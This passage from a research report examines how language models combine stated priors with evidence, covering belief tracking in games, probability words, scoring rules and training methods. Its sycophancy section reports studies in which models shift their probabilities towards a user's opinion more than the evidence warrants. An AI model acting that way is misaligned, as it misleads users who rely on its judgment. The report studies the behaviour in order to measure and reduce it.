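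All the slopes were below 1, and Imran and colleagues could not fully explain why. The slope was lower when the evidence was less probable text, which suggests that the measurement is partly responsible. The probability of an exact sentence depends on details of wording that are unrelated to a favourite author. This adds noise to the expected updates, which flattens the fitted line even if the model weighs the evidence correctly.

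The rise with scale is also limited evidence about current products, because the largest model had under 15 billion parameters and none of the models had gone through post-training. In Laubrock's experiment, post-training switched most models from underweighting a stated share to overweighting it.

### Fifteen rounds against the same opponent

Long conversations are harder, because each new piece of evidence has to count as much as the first. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* tracked both the BCC and the slope round by round, and found that Llama 3.1 70B's later updates were too small.

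In the simplest game, two players repeatedly choose action A or B. The prompt describes two types of opponent, for example one who plays A 28% of the time and one who plays it 63% of the time, without identifying which one the model faces. Each time the opponent plays A, the model's log-odds for the second type should rise by 0.81 nats, and each time the opponent plays B, they should fall by 0.67 nats, whether in round 1 or round 15. The other games are a small version of poker and The Chameleon, in which players look for the one person who doesn't know a secret word.

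The researchers measured two kinds of belief about the opponent's type in Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. They measured the stated belief by asking the model for the type and taking the probabilities it gave to the possible answers. They measured the internal belief by training a linear classifier to predict the type from the numbers inside the model's middle layers, using games in which they knew the correct answer.

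Internal beliefs were more accurate in four of five tests. The exception was the secret word, for which the researchers could not train an ordinary classifier. To check whether the classifier was doing the reasoning itself, they trained another linear classifier directly on the facts in the prompt. It did no better than chance at identifying the opponent's type, so the model must have done much of the reasoning.

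The gap suggests that decision models which read their probabilities off the answer words also leave useful information behind, which further training might recover.

Both kinds of belief became less coherent as the games went on. The BCC of the internal beliefs fell below half its starting value by round 10 in the simple game, and by the third turn in the other two. Llama's slope in the simple game started near 1 and then fell below it.

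Here new evidence counted for too little, whereas with coin flips old evidence lost its weight. A model would show this pattern if it judged the opponent by the average of past actions instead of adding up the evidence from each one, because a tenth action changes an average much less than a second one does. The researchers did not test this explanation.

The stated beliefs of three more recent models, GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, also became less coherent over the rounds, but to a lesser degree. The decline was slower in GPT-5 and Claude, which could reason in writing before they answered.

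### What "I think this is spam" can mean

A user's opinion is a common kind of background belief, and it is the hardest to assign a correct weight. Suppose someone at the law firm adds "I think this is spam" to an email that contains a link to an unknown website. Without that sentence, the firm's spam rate of 10% and the link's likelihood ratio of 4 give a probability of 31%. With it, the right answer depends on where the opinion comes from:

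| What the user knows | Role of the opinion | Correct probability |
|---|---|---|
| The sender, but not the content, which makes spam 70% likely | A prior that replaces the 10% | 90% |
| The whole email, which the user judges with some skill | Testimony with its own likelihood ratio, here 3 | 57% |
| Only the link, which the model can also see | A repetition of known evidence | 31% |

The likelihood ratio of a user's opinion depends on the user's track record. If a user labels 90% of spam as spam but also labels 30% of legitimate mail as spam, the ratio for a "spam" label is 3. If the user calls everything spam, the ratio is 1, so the model should ignore that user's opinion.

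The user may also just want the model to agree. That wish is not evidence about the email, so the answer should stay at 31%. A model that raises it anyway is sycophantic, meaning it agrees with users more than the evidence warrants. An observer who sees the answer rise from 31% to 57% cannot tell whether the model treated the user's opinion as evidence or was sycophantic.

### Separating testimony from flattery

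Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, tried to separate a model's own beliefs from a user's opinion by changing who holds the opinion. They asked for the same probability with three prompts. The first gave only a piece of evidence. The second introduced the evidence with someone else's view, as in "Emma believes the conversation will end with a deal because the following happens". The third replaced "Emma believes" with "I believe".

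If Emma and the user are equally reliable, their opinions should carry equal weight. Any further shift towards the user's view then has to come from the fact that the user holds it. Atwell and colleagues measure this as a difference in log-odds:

user effect = log-odds(answer after "I believe") − log-odds(answer after "Emma believes")

The researchers used three tasks in which reasonable people can be unsure. The models predicted how negotiations and online arguments would end, judged whether actions in short stories were moral, and judged whether behaviour was socially acceptable. For the first two tasks, an OpenAI model wrote evidence that should make the outcome more likely, such as a remark that both negotiators are willing to compromise. For the third, the evidence was the country where the behaviour took place.

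The table shows how far the other person's opinion moved each model beyond the evidence alone, and how much further the user's opinion moved it. The last column shows the user effect applied to an answer of 50%.

| Model | Other person's opinion (nats) | User effect (nats) | 50% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.04 | 1.16 | 76% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.08 | 0.62 | 65% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.26 | 0.35 | 59% |
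| Phi-4 14B | 0.18 | 0.20 | 55% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.32 | 0.08 | 52% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 52% |

Every model gave an opinion more weight when it came from the user than when it came from someone else. The effect was large in the two Llama models, which barely reacted to someone else's opinion, and small in the two commercial models. The size of the effect also depended on the method. In the smaller Llama model, it fell from 1.16 to 0.35 nats when Atwell and colleagues asked each question five times with some randomness in the answers.

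The second and third prompts make a good comparison because only the speaker changes. The first and second are harder to compare because they present the event differently. The first presents it as fact ("Suppose we know that the following happens"), whereas the second gives it only as Emma's reason for her view. A model that gives Emma's account less weight could reasonably update less, so the small response to other people's opinions may partly reflect weaker evidence.

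The assumption of equal reliability is reasonable in these tasks, where neither Emma nor the user has special access to the facts. It would fail for many ordinary requests. For example, someone who asks about a noise in their own car has heard it, so a model should give their opinion more weight than a stranger's.

Atwell and colleagues also checked the models' answers against Bayes' theorem, using each model's own prior and likelihoods as in the supplier example. Even without a user's opinion in the prompt, the answers were typically 20 to 45 percentage points away from the implied posterior. Adding the opinion changed this error by between −3 and +6 points, so for these models sycophancy was a small problem compared with their existing incoherence.

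In some cases the user's opinion reduced the model's error. When an opinion pushes a model further in the direction it moved after reading the evidence, the error shrinks if the model had moved too little and grows if it had already moved too far. Atwell and colleagues found this pattern in nearly every model. It follows almost entirely from the arithmetic, but it does show that someone who tests only accuracy could mistake flattery for good reasoning.

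Knowing the true outcomes made it possible to calibrate a model's priors. Calibrating the priors alone made the model less coherent, but also adjusting the posterior odds to match, as the law firm did for its own spam rate, reduced the error.

A user can avoid much of the ambiguity by describing the source of an opinion. "The foreman suspects a bad batch, and 30 of his last 50 suspicions were right" gives a model far more information than "I think this is a bad batch". If the foreman's record also includes the bad batches he missed and the good ones he passed, the user can instead leave his opinion out of the text, calculate its likelihood ratio from the record, and multiply the model's odds by that ratio. This method is valid only if the foreman's opinion adds information to what the model has already read.

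### When the prior is "unlikely"

People often express their confidence in an opinion with a word such as "probably" instead of a number. The strength of the word should affect the model's answer, and there are signs that it does. In a small test of Llama 3.2 3B, Atwell and colleagues replaced "I believe" with "I'm pretty sure", and the user effect rose from 0.62 to 0.86 nats. With "I think", it was 0.59.

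Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, tested whether models understand words like "likely" when they describe someone else's belief. They showed 94 people sentences like "Maria believes it is likely that her boss has two pets" and asked how probable Maria thinks it is. They then asked ten language models the same questions, and seven chose numbers much as people did.

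The models did worse on statements they could already classify as true or false. They read the same word as a higher probability in a true statement than in a false one, and this bias was much stronger than in people. The bias is a particular problem for testimony. Suppose a colleague says an email is "unlikely" to be spam, but the model's prior favors spam. The model may then read "unlikely" as 35% when the colleague meant 20%. If it then combines the 35% with its prior, it counts the prior twice.

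Newer models still interpret some probability words differently from people. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) asked 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, to assign probabilities to eleven expressions without any context. On average, the models ranked the expressions in the same order as people but gave most of them higher numbers. The largest difference was for "possible", which averaged about 51% for the models and 37% for people. If a user means 37% and the model takes it to mean 51%, evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4 leads to 81% instead of 70%.

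People also don't use "likely" and "unlikely" as exact opposites. The probabilities they give for the two words add up to about 85%, while the models' add up to about 96%. The models treat the words more like exact opposites, whose probabilities would add up to 100%, and this doesn't match what a human writer means.

Petridis and colleagues also asked each model to turn a number into a word and then, in a new request, to turn the word back into a number. The average error was 4.5 percentage points for GPT-5.5, 6.6 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 15 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Llama 3 8B was off by 27.7 points, more than the 25 it would have been off by if it had always answered 50%. Even a small error matters for rare events. If 5% becomes 10%, the log-odds rise by 0.75 nats, about a quarter of the effect of the camera's flag.

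A model's own hedges need to be interpreted separately from people's. In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Jinhao Duan, Zicheng Liu and colleagues (2026) built a table of the numbers that people attach to 115 expressions and used it to convert GPT-4o's and DeepSeek-V3.1's hedges into probabilities of being right. The results were usually better than chance, but they were worse than chance for GPT-4o on a set of school mathematics problems. Learning the numbers from each model's record of right and wrong answers worked better. A company that passes one model's "likely" to another as a prior should therefore first check how often the first model's "likely" answers are right.

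The closest test of priors stated in words is *QUITE* (Schrader, Lange and colleagues, 2024). It contains 30 small networks of causes and effects, on subjects such as medicine and car insurance. Each network is written in two versions. One gives probabilities as percentages, for example that 2% of car owners are psychopathic in their attitude to risk. The other uses words, in this case "almost no chance". Schrader and colleagues chose the words using a survey of more than 100 people, and used the second-closest expression in 10% of cases to imitate differences between speakers. In the test, a model reads some observations and calculates a probability.

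Every system did worse on the version in words. Some of the loss is unavoidable, because a reader can't recover an exact percentage from "little chance". Words also obscure that the probabilities must add up to 100%. If four causes have probabilities of 20, 20, 30 and 30%, a writer might call each one unlikely, although one of them must be the true cause.

The language models, which are now old, also did poorly with percentages when reasoning from an effect back to its cause, where Bayes' theorem is most useful. A system that translated the text into a formal program and ran it to calculate the answer did much better.

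None of these studies changed only the word that expresses the prior and measured the effect on the posterior. A tester could do this by asking the model what probability it assigns to "unlikely" and to "likely", then putting each word in front of the same evidence. If the model gives 20% and 75%, the log odds of its two answers should differ by 2.48 nats.

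## Training models to update

Many models in these experiments gave a written prior too much or too little weight. Developers can try to correct this in training, where a model answers questions with known outcomes and an algorithm adjusts its parameters to improve its score. Whether this teaches the model to use a written prior depends on the scoring rule and the training examples.

### Scores that reward the true probability

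Suppose a model gives a probability of q that a part is defective. Under the log score, it receives ln q if the part is defective and ln(1 − q) if it is sound. If the true probability given everything in the text is p, the average score is:

p × ln q + (1 − p) × ln(1 − q)

The derivative with respect to q is p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q), which is zero only at q = p, so the model cannot raise its average score by exaggerating or hedging. For a flagged part from the line with 2% defects, the correct answer of 29% scores −0.60 on average. An answer of 95%, which would be right if half the parts were defective, scores −2.18.

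Statisticians call a score proper if no answer does better on average than the true probability, and strictly proper if every other answer does worse. Squared error is also strictly proper. If Y is 1 for a defective part and 0 for a sound one, then:

average of (q − Y)² = (q − p)² + p × (1 − p)

The last term does not depend on the answer, so the error is smallest at q = p. A model can therefore learn to answer 29% from examples that only record whether each part was defective.

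Some plausible scores do not give a model the highest average reward for reporting the true probabilities. Suppose the reward is the probability the model gave to the correct option. If a ticket is drawn at random from a bag with 40% A, 30% B, 20% C and 10% D, reporting those shares earns 0.30 on average, while putting 100% on A earns 0.40. Training with this reward would teach a model to be certain of its best guess.

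Language models already learn from a proper score. *Everything Is Prediction*, a review of machine learning as Bayesian inference, describes next-token training as estimating probabilities with the log score. But this training scores predictions of the next word in a text, and that word may not reflect the truth about a part or an email. If writers who state a base rate seldom go on to give a verdict that uses it, a model can score well without using the base rate either. This may be one reason Laubrock's base models underweighted the stated share of AI texts.

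### What the training examples have to contain

Under a proper score, the best answer is the probability of the outcome given the whole input, as found in the training data. A stated prior affects that probability only if the prior varies between examples and the outcomes vary with it. The table shows the best-scoring answers for a flagged part after training on four imaginary sets of inspection reports.

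| Training reports | Answer when told 2% | Answer when told 20% |
|---|---|---|
| All state 2%, correctly | 29% | Not determined |
| Half state 2% and half 20%, but the true rate is always 2% | 29% | 29% |
| Half state 2% and half 20%, but one in five gives the other line's rate | 54% | 80% |
| Half state 2% and half 20%, all correctly | 29% | 83% |

The first set doesn't train a model to use the sentence, and the second trains it to ignore the sentence. In the third set, the log-odds of the two answers differ by 1.20 nats instead of 2.51, so a model that learned perfectly would give the stated rate 48% of its proper weight. A model can therefore underweight the stated rate because it has learned correctly from unreliable examples.

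A model learns little about priors from even a good set of reports if the evidence makes most cases clear. The email with a link is 31% likely to be spam at the law firm. Answering 80%, as if the email were at the retailer, lowers the expected log score by 0.57 nats. For an email with a likelihood ratio of 10,000, the same mistake about the prior lowers it by only 0.001 nats.

Training on labelled examples can also teach a model a base rate without teaching it to use one stated as text. In *Commit or Abstain?*, Demir (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on 10,000 legal questions. Each asked which of five statements described a court's ruling, with "none of these" as a sixth option. In the test, "none" was correct for 31% of questions. The published error rates imply that the model chose "none" for 64% of questions before training and 24% after training on correct answers. Its accuracy rose from 43.6%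 to 74.9%, and its calibration error fell from 0.504 to 0.023.

That is a large improvement, but the prompt did not include the 31%. A law firm whose searches almost always find the right ruling would need a lower rate of "none", and this training did not teach the model to adjust if someone states that rate.

### What TypeSafe has disclosed about Jev

TypeSafe has published the name and aim of its training method, Reinforcement Learning for Calibrated Decisions (RLCD). Almeida writes that the usual methods for language models reward responses that people prefer or outputs that a program can verify, while RLCD rewards "epistemically honest probabilities". Demir, citing TypeSafe's documentation, adds that RLCD optimizes the probabilities against outcomes.

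This description fits a proper scoring rule, but neither account names one. Demir also cites Gao and Wang's open implementation of RLCD, which uses strictly proper rules. Gao and Wang are outside developers, so their choice does not establish what TypeSafe uses.

The training questions are just as important, but TypeSafe has not described them in either account, so it is unclear whether they contain stated priors or whether their answers depend on chance.

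If few of its training answers depended on chance, Jev could have learned to exaggerate the probability of the most common ticket label even under a proper score. An improper score that rewarded certainty in every best guess could also explain the exaggeration, but it should have damaged Jev's calibration on ordinary questions too, and that calibration was fairly good. A shortage of training questions about chance therefore seems more likely. Bongard, whose training included exact probabilities, handled equal chances well.

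### Imitating a Bayesian assistant

When a correct update is easy to calculate, a developer can train a model to imitate a program that performs it. Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) did this with a simulated flight-booking service in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*.

In each of five rounds, an assistant recommends one of three flights and then learns which one the user prefers. The flights differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. A user can have a strong or weak preference for high or low values of each feature, or no preference, which gives 624 possible users. The assistant has to infer the user's preferences from their choices.

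The Bayesian assistant starts by treating all 624 possible users as equally likely. After each choice, it rules out those who would have chosen differently and recommends a flight based on those that remain. Its recommendations matched the user's choice 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five.

Qiu and colleagues trained three language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on ten conversations per user. One version of each learned to repeat the Bayesian assistant's recommendations, including the wrong ones. Another learned from an assistant that always recommended the flight the user would choose. The table shows accuracy in the final round. The models trained only on flights, so the last two columns measure transfer to other tasks.

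| Model | Training | Flights | Hotels | Web shopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | None | 37% | 37% | 54% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Correct answers | 61% | 53% | 61% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Bayesian assistant | 76% | 66% | 73% |
| Llama 3 8B | None | 38% | 41% | 59% |
| Llama 3 8B | Correct answers | 62% | 56% | 63% |
| Llama 3 8B | Bayesian assistant | 75% | 65% | 70% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | None | 37% | 36% | 43% |
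| Qwen 2.5 7B | Correct answers | 53% | 48% | 66% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Bayesian assistant | 68% | 59% | 69% |

Training on the Bayesian assistant's educated guesses worked better than training on the correct answers, even though the log score on correct answers already rewards the true probabilities. In the first round, the correct answer depends on preferences that the conversation has not yet revealed, so much of the training signal is noise. The assistant's recommendation avoids this noise because it depends only on what the model can read.

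Training a model to imitate the Bayesian assistant's recommendations can teach it the wrong probabilities. Suppose the three flights have a 50%, 30% and 20% chance of being the user's choice. The assistant always recommends the first flight, so a perfect imitator would give it 100%. Training on correct answers with the log score would teach a model to report the actual chances. A decision model that learns from the assistant should therefore be trained on the assistant's full set of probabilities.

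The transfer to web shopping is the most promising result, because the products were real and nobody could write down every possible preference. But the experiment did not test a written prior, because the text never stated how common each preference was and the assistant started from the same uniform prior in every training conversation. Teaching with other priors worked about as well, but that doesn't show whether a model can follow a prior it reads.

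A test with 500 people showed why a stated prior could be useful. The untrained models recommended flights well from the first interaction but did not improve after that. Qiu and colleagues attribute the good start to predictable tastes, such as a preference for cheap flights, which the models' priors already reflected. The Bayesian assistant's uniform prior favored no preference over another. A company could add the sentence "most of our customers want the cheapest flight", and a model that updates correctly should rely on it at first, then less as the customer makes choices.

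In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) tested whether the trained Gemma models use a prior they already contain. They averaged the model's internal activity over 500 examples in which the evidence pointed strongly to one preference, such as a liking for low prices. They then blended this average into the activity for another conversation, across eight layers and more than 30 tokens, and checked whether the recommendation changed when it should have.

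The model trained to imitate the Bayesian assistant responded correctly in 77% of cases, with equal weight given to cases that called for a change and cases that did not. The model trained on correct answers scored 52%, about the same as guessing. Random changes of the same size had almost no effect, so the content of the inserted prior mattered.

Tsvilodub and colleagues also estimated the preferences encoded in each model and used them to calculate the best flight. This raised agreement with the Bayesian assistant only from 84% to 86% for the imitator, but from 69% to 78% for the other model. The imitator was therefore better at both forming beliefs and using them. It can act on a prior inserted into its activity, but a prior stated in a sentence would have to produce a similar internal state, and the study did not test whether it does.

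### Putting the result of thinking into a single pass

A decision model cannot write out a calculation before it answers, but it can learn from a model that does. Duan and colleagues trained SII-Decision this way, using the same open-weight language model as teacher and student. The teacher reasons in writing before it answers, while the student answers immediately.

For each training question, the teacher produces two separate chains of reasoning. After each one, the researchers record the probabilities it gives to the answer labels, then average the two results. If the chains end with 90% and 70% for option A, the target is 80%. The main part of the student's training loss is:

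loss = −sum of t × ln s over all options

Here t is the teacher's probability for an option and s is the student's. The loss is smallest when the two agree, so the student learns the teacher's probabilities, including any errors, and the questions don't need correct labels. An additional penalty keeps the student close to the original model.

Duan and colleagues trained the larger version, SII-Decision-27B, on 39,279 questions. It answered 79.2% of their benchmark questions correctly, slightly more than Jev and almost as many as its teacher. Its calibration error was 0.015, and a typical answer took 0.11 seconds. The model recovered most of the benefit of thinking on tasks like recognizing what a customer wants, but a quarter or less on two sets of hard reasoning questions, probably because one pass cannot reproduce a long series of intermediate results.

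Duan and colleagues did not report results for SII-Decision on their ticket problems, so we don't know how it uses stated priors. Its teacher solved those problems almost perfectly after thinking, but SII-Decision may not learn the same skill from it, because the teacher wrote its probabilities as numbers in that test, while SII-Decision learns from the probabilities of the answer labels.

This difference could make the student badly overconfident. Suppose the teacher reasons that A is the best choice, with a 40% chance of being correct. When it completes "The correct answer is", it will probably put nearly all its probability on A. The student would then learn to report nearly 100% instead of 40%, which is the kind of error Jev made. Using the numbers in the teacher's written answer as the target would avoid this.

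The selection of questions may add to the problem. When choosing the last 10,000 or so, Duan and colleagues left out any question where the two chains preferred different options. This removes some unclear or faulty questions, but it can also remove the ambiguous cases where a prior matters most.

Generating thousands of ticket problems might not work as a remedy, though it would be easy. In earlier experiments, Duan and colleagues found that questions built from fixed templates taught the student the template and did not improve its answers to real questions.

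The calculation should not be an obstacle in simple cases. A model turns its scores for the options into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. If each score is the log of the prior plus the log of the likelihood, the result is exactly the posterior. In one pass, the model would only have to read each option's prior and likelihood, convert them to logs and add them.

### Training beliefs, actions or both

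A user often needs a decision as well as a probability. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, separated the two in training. They used invented problems with a known posterior p, so they could reward a stated probability q directly:

reward = 1 − (q − p)²

This has the same best answer as squared error on outcomes, without the noise from individual cases. Another version rewarded the model only for choosing the action with the lowest expected cost.

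Training models on probabilities improved their probabilities but not necessarily their decisions. Models trained on decisions made better decisions without a matching improvement in their probabilities, perhaps because they learned a shortcut. Rewarding both improved both, as long as the test used the same answer format as the training.

The priors in these problems came from labelled examples instead of a stated percentage. In the simplest version, the model saw only the outcomes of 50 earlier cases, so the correct answer was their base rate. Before extra training, GPT-5.5 made perfect decisions in this version with a medium amount of thinking, but without thinking it often chose actions that did not fit its own stated probability.

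*Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) describes training models to act on their existing beliefs. The researchers first asked a model for a probability several times and averaged the answers. In a new conversation, they added the penalty for each mistake and asked for a probability and an action. They trained the model to give the earlier average and the action that follows from it under those penalties.

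One case concerns a student who may drop out. Unnecessary support costs 100 and failing to help a student who drops out costs 1,000, so support is worthwhile if the probability of dropping out is at least:

100 / (100 + 1,000) = 9.1%

Changing these costs should change the threshold but not the probability. Yet when Yamin and colleagues added costs to the prompt, the probabilities given by the six small models they tested shifted much more than random variation would explain. When the models answered without written reasoning, a quarter to a half of their actions also contradicted the probability in the same answer.

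Training reduced both errors, even on subjects absent from the training data. When the three strongest models wrote out their reasoning, they chose the wrong action for their stated belief in fewer than 2% of cases with familiar descriptions of the costs. Models did worse with new descriptions. Among those trained to answer directly, the error rate was still 16% to 43% when the training data left out an entire type of description.

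This method leaves errors in the belief itself uncorrected, so a model that gives a base rate half its proper weight learns to act consistently on the wrong posterior. An earlier study, *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning* (Betz and Richardson, 2023), has a similar limit. It found that small language models gradually became more coherent when they trained on texts they had generated themselves, but coherence among a model's own beliefs does not guarantee that a user's figure influences them.

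However, a developer could adapt Yamin and colleagues' approach to stated priors. The developer could record the model's answer for an email with a stated spam rate of 50%, subtract 2.197 nats from its log-odds, and use the result as the target for the same email with a stated rate of 10%. This would teach the model the correct change even when nobody knows the email's true probability of being spam. The developer would still need to check the answers at 50% against real outcomes, since any error in them would carry over to the new targets.

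### Predictors that take the prior as an input

Some researchers have built predictors that receive a prior along with the data, so the user can change the prior without retraining. *Amortized Probabilistic Conditioning for Optimization, Simulation and Inference* (Chang, Loka and colleagues, 2024) introduced one called the Amortized Conditioning Engine. It is a transformer that accepts a prior for each unknown quantity as a histogram, a list of probabilities for ranges of values.

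Its training meets the condition in the last row of the inspection table. A program picks a prior at random, draws the unknown quantity from that prior, and then generates data. The outcomes therefore follow the stated prior, and the prior changes from example to example. For a bell curve with an unknown mean and spread, the researchers found that the results closely matched the exact posteriors under different priors. By contrast, the transformer that Aswadi and colleagues trained on coin flips learned from a single fixed prior.

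*Distribution Transformers* (Whittle, Ziomek and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer design that takes the prior as a weighted mixture of bell curves and returns the posterior in the same form, so the posterior can serve as the prior for the next observation. On several inference problems, the design matched or exceeded the accuracy of established approximate methods and was much faster.

Neither system takes a sentence such as "defects are rare on this line" as input. LLM Processes, a method by Requeima, Bronskill and colleagues (2024), does accept background knowledge in words. It gives an ordinary language model a description and some numerical data, then turns the model's probabilities for the next digits into a distribution over numbers. For example, a user can include in the description that a series of share prices belongs to a company that later went out of business.

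In these tests, relevant text changed the forecasts in sensible ways and could make them more accurate. But a verbal description has no exact posterior to compare with, so the tests do not show whether the model gave the text the right weight. The method also relies on the language model's ordinary training and does not train it on varying priors.

A decision model could combine the strengths of both approaches. Developers could resample labelled emails so that spam makes up 2%, 10% or 50%, much as Iqbal and colleagues did to test Jev. They would write each share into the state, as a number or in words, and train the model with the log score. Because the emails within each class stay the same, the model gets the best score only if it shifts the log-odds by the right amount. To check that the model had learned more than a template, they would test it on shares, wordings and subjects absent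 from the training data.
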